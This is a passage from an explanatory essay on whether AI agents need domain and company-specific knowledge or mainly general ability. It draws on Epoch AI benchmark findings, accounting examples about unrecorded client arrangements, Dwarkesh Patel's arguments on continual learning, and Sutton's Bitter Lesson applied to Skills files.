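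Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models turned out not to be exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern in May, using separate scores for software engineering and mathematics. Claude models still did better than expected in software, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their expected level in mathematics, a smaller gap than earlier models had.

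This is close to a comparison of models with equal general ability and different training, although nobody controlled the training. It suggests that a developer's priorities shift a model's strengths somewhat, in addition to a large improvement shared across fields. It can't show whether coding has improved faster than everything else, because the method rescales each field's scores to match the general index, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains. Repeating the analysis with law and accounting benchmarks would be more relevant to the professions.

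Even in a contingent world, Epoch AI expects broad improvement to continue as long as developers can get the right data and enough computing power. But progress in coding wouldn't help much with accounting, and developers would have to pay for each improvement separately.

### How general ability can replace expertise

A capable agent doesn't need to know a rule in advance if it can find it. An agent that had never heard of the $5,000 rule could look through three years of the company's entries and notice that a $4,900 licence was expensed immediately while a $5,200 one was spread over a year. With enough examples, it could narrow the threshold to between those amounts and guess $5,000 because it is a round number. If it sorted the entries by subsidiary, it would also notice that one subsidiary treats small payments differently.

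The agent could then ask the finance director one question to confirm what it had found. It would have used reasoning in place of expertise, but only by reading thousands of entries that an experienced employee would never open. It might also infer the wrong rule. If every payment just above $5,000 happened to be for insurance, the agent might conclude that the company treats insurance differently.

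Zhang's mathematical genius faces the same difficulties, but they matter less for an agent, which reads quickly and can save the rule instead of working it out again next month. As models become cheaper and make fewer mistakes, they weaken the second premise of the expertise argument, that an agent can't cheaply make up for missing expertise by reasoning.

Failures in software also suggest that better general ability would help. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site argues that agents working alone on software do worse than a person given three hours mainly because they are bad agents or confused. Some later evidence supports this. GPT-6 Astra completed only 8% of the *SWE-CoWork* assignments even when it had all the requirements.

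The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took nearly the opposite view of work outside coding. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a response to an October 2025 interview, he judged that missing context and particular weaknesses, especially in using computers, held agents back more than a lack of intelligence did. Computer use has improved greatly since then, so missing context would now be the larger of the two problems.

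### Facts that an agent cannot infer

Reasoning can't recover a fact that has left no evidence. Suppose a firm normally gives its clients 30 days to pay. Last week, the finance director phoned one client, a fruit grower, and promised that this year's invoice could wait until after the harvest. Nobody wrote the promise down, and the invoice isn't due yet. The firm's files would look the same if the call had never happened. Any agent that relies on those files, however intelligent, must treat the client the same way in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them.

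General ability can still help the agent decide when to ask. If the firm has 300 clients and nine have private arrangements, an agent that always applies the normal terms handles 97% of clients correctly. Asking about every client would find all nine exceptions but take 300 questions. A perceptive agent might notice that 30 clients have often paid late without receiving a reminder, and ask only about them. If seven of the nine are in that group, the agent finds most of the exceptions with a tenth of the questions. It would probably miss the fruit grower, whose arrangement is new.

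A newly hired accountant with 20 years' experience wouldn't know about the phone call either. Examples like this support the claim that agents lack organisational knowledge, and are little evidence of whether they lack an accountant's professional expertise. But a human newcomer will probably hear about the fruit grower over lunch, or after sending one unwelcome reminder, and will remember it.

### Patel's argument about learning on the job

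Five months before Zhang and Murag's talk, Patel (2025) centred an argument on this difference between people and models. He wrote in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make many small improvements as they practise, and less because of raw intelligence. Language models don't improve this way, and users have no good way to give them high-level feedback.

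The evidence was largely Patel's own experience. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to use language models to help produce the podcast, and rated them 5 out of 10 at jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips to post. When Patel and a model wrote an essay together, the model could make good suggestions after Patel had rewritten its first few paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned about Patel's taste when the session ended.

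Patel thinks written instructions wouldn't solve the problem. If a saxophone teacher sent each student away after the first mistake, wrote down what went wrong and gave the notes to the next beginner, nobody would learn to play, however good the notes became.

This objection applies to Skills as well as to the idea that agents merely need more facts. It is strongest for physical and perceptual skills, which are hard to put into words. SkillPlumber gives each new agent notes revised after the previous agent failed, much like the saxophone lesson. The method worked fairly well, but its tasks had a verifier, and most could be described in text.

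Patel also disagreed with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers. Bricken had said that even if AI progress stalled, companies could automate most office tasks within five years by collecting data on them. Patel thought that in that case fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, and even odds that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

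In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued against the developers by pointing to their spending on expert tasks. Training models in advance on every program an office worker might use is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, so if that training is necessary, human-like learning can't be close. Patel considered the objection that teaching a skill once in training is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel agreed that this makes sense for browsers and other common tools, but replied that most jobs need skills specific to one company.

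Patel illustrated this with a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel's point was that each laboratory prepares slides differently and the biologist's next small task would need another training project, whereas an employee can learn both tasks without such projects.

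On this account, agents lack both expertise and the means to acquire it. Under Chollet's definition, lacking the means to acquire expertise is a lack of intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a related weakness on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

### What Patel changed in November 2026

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier that year, superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away. Patel now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

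Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2024, models could barely solve high school competition problems. By autumn 2026, one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepted that the models were better at proving things than at asking deep questions or founding new fields, but argued that AI research mostly needs the kind of ability used in proofs, because a laboratory looking for a method that measurably improves its models can test thousands of ideas without a new theory. He also cited internal figures showing that Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

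Patel still doubted that models could learn on the job. In the reply to objections 11 days later, Patel said that they lacked basic learning abilities and that this made them less productive. GPT-6 could solve famous mathematical problems, Patel wrote, but "it can't be my video editor". Patel had, however, changed position on whether such a model could help build a better learner. In December 2025, Patel had called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build general AI. By November 2026, Patel expected automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there had been between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

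If this forecast is right, general ability matters most in the long run, because systems good at AI research would produce systems good at learning everything else. But the forecast is about future models, and its premise is that the models of late 2026 still couldn't learn a job as people do. A better learner would also need something to learn from. It might grasp the $5,000 rule from one correction, where today's agents need a written procedure, but somebody at the company would still have to correct it.

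### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is the best-known argument against supplying knowledge by hand. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of the subject into programs. This helped at first, but general methods that used more computing power for search and learning eventually did better. The lesson was bitter because the researchers had put so much work into knowledge that turned out not to be needed.

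Much the same happened to expert systems, and it could happen to Skills. A company might spend a year writing procedures that the next model doesn't need. Software already shows signs of this, as public Skills added almost nothing and OpenAI advised developers to cut unnecessary text from their instruction files.

The bitter lesson applies to knowledge a system can discover for itself. A program can learn which moves are good in Go by playing against itself, because the rules of the game determine who wins. But it could simulate a million companies without learning that a particular company chose $5,000 as its accounting threshold, since nothing about accounting required that number. More computing power helps an agent search the company's records for the threshold, but only if the records contain evidence of it.

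Skills are also much easier to abandon than the systems Sutton criticised. Researchers built those whole systems around human knowledge, whereas a Skill is a text file that a company can delete when a new model does as well without it. A Skill that explains how hydrologists calculate flood risk may not be useful for long, because the method is in textbooks and a better model may choose it unprompted. But the finance director's note about the fruit grower will be useful until the harvest, whichever model reads it.
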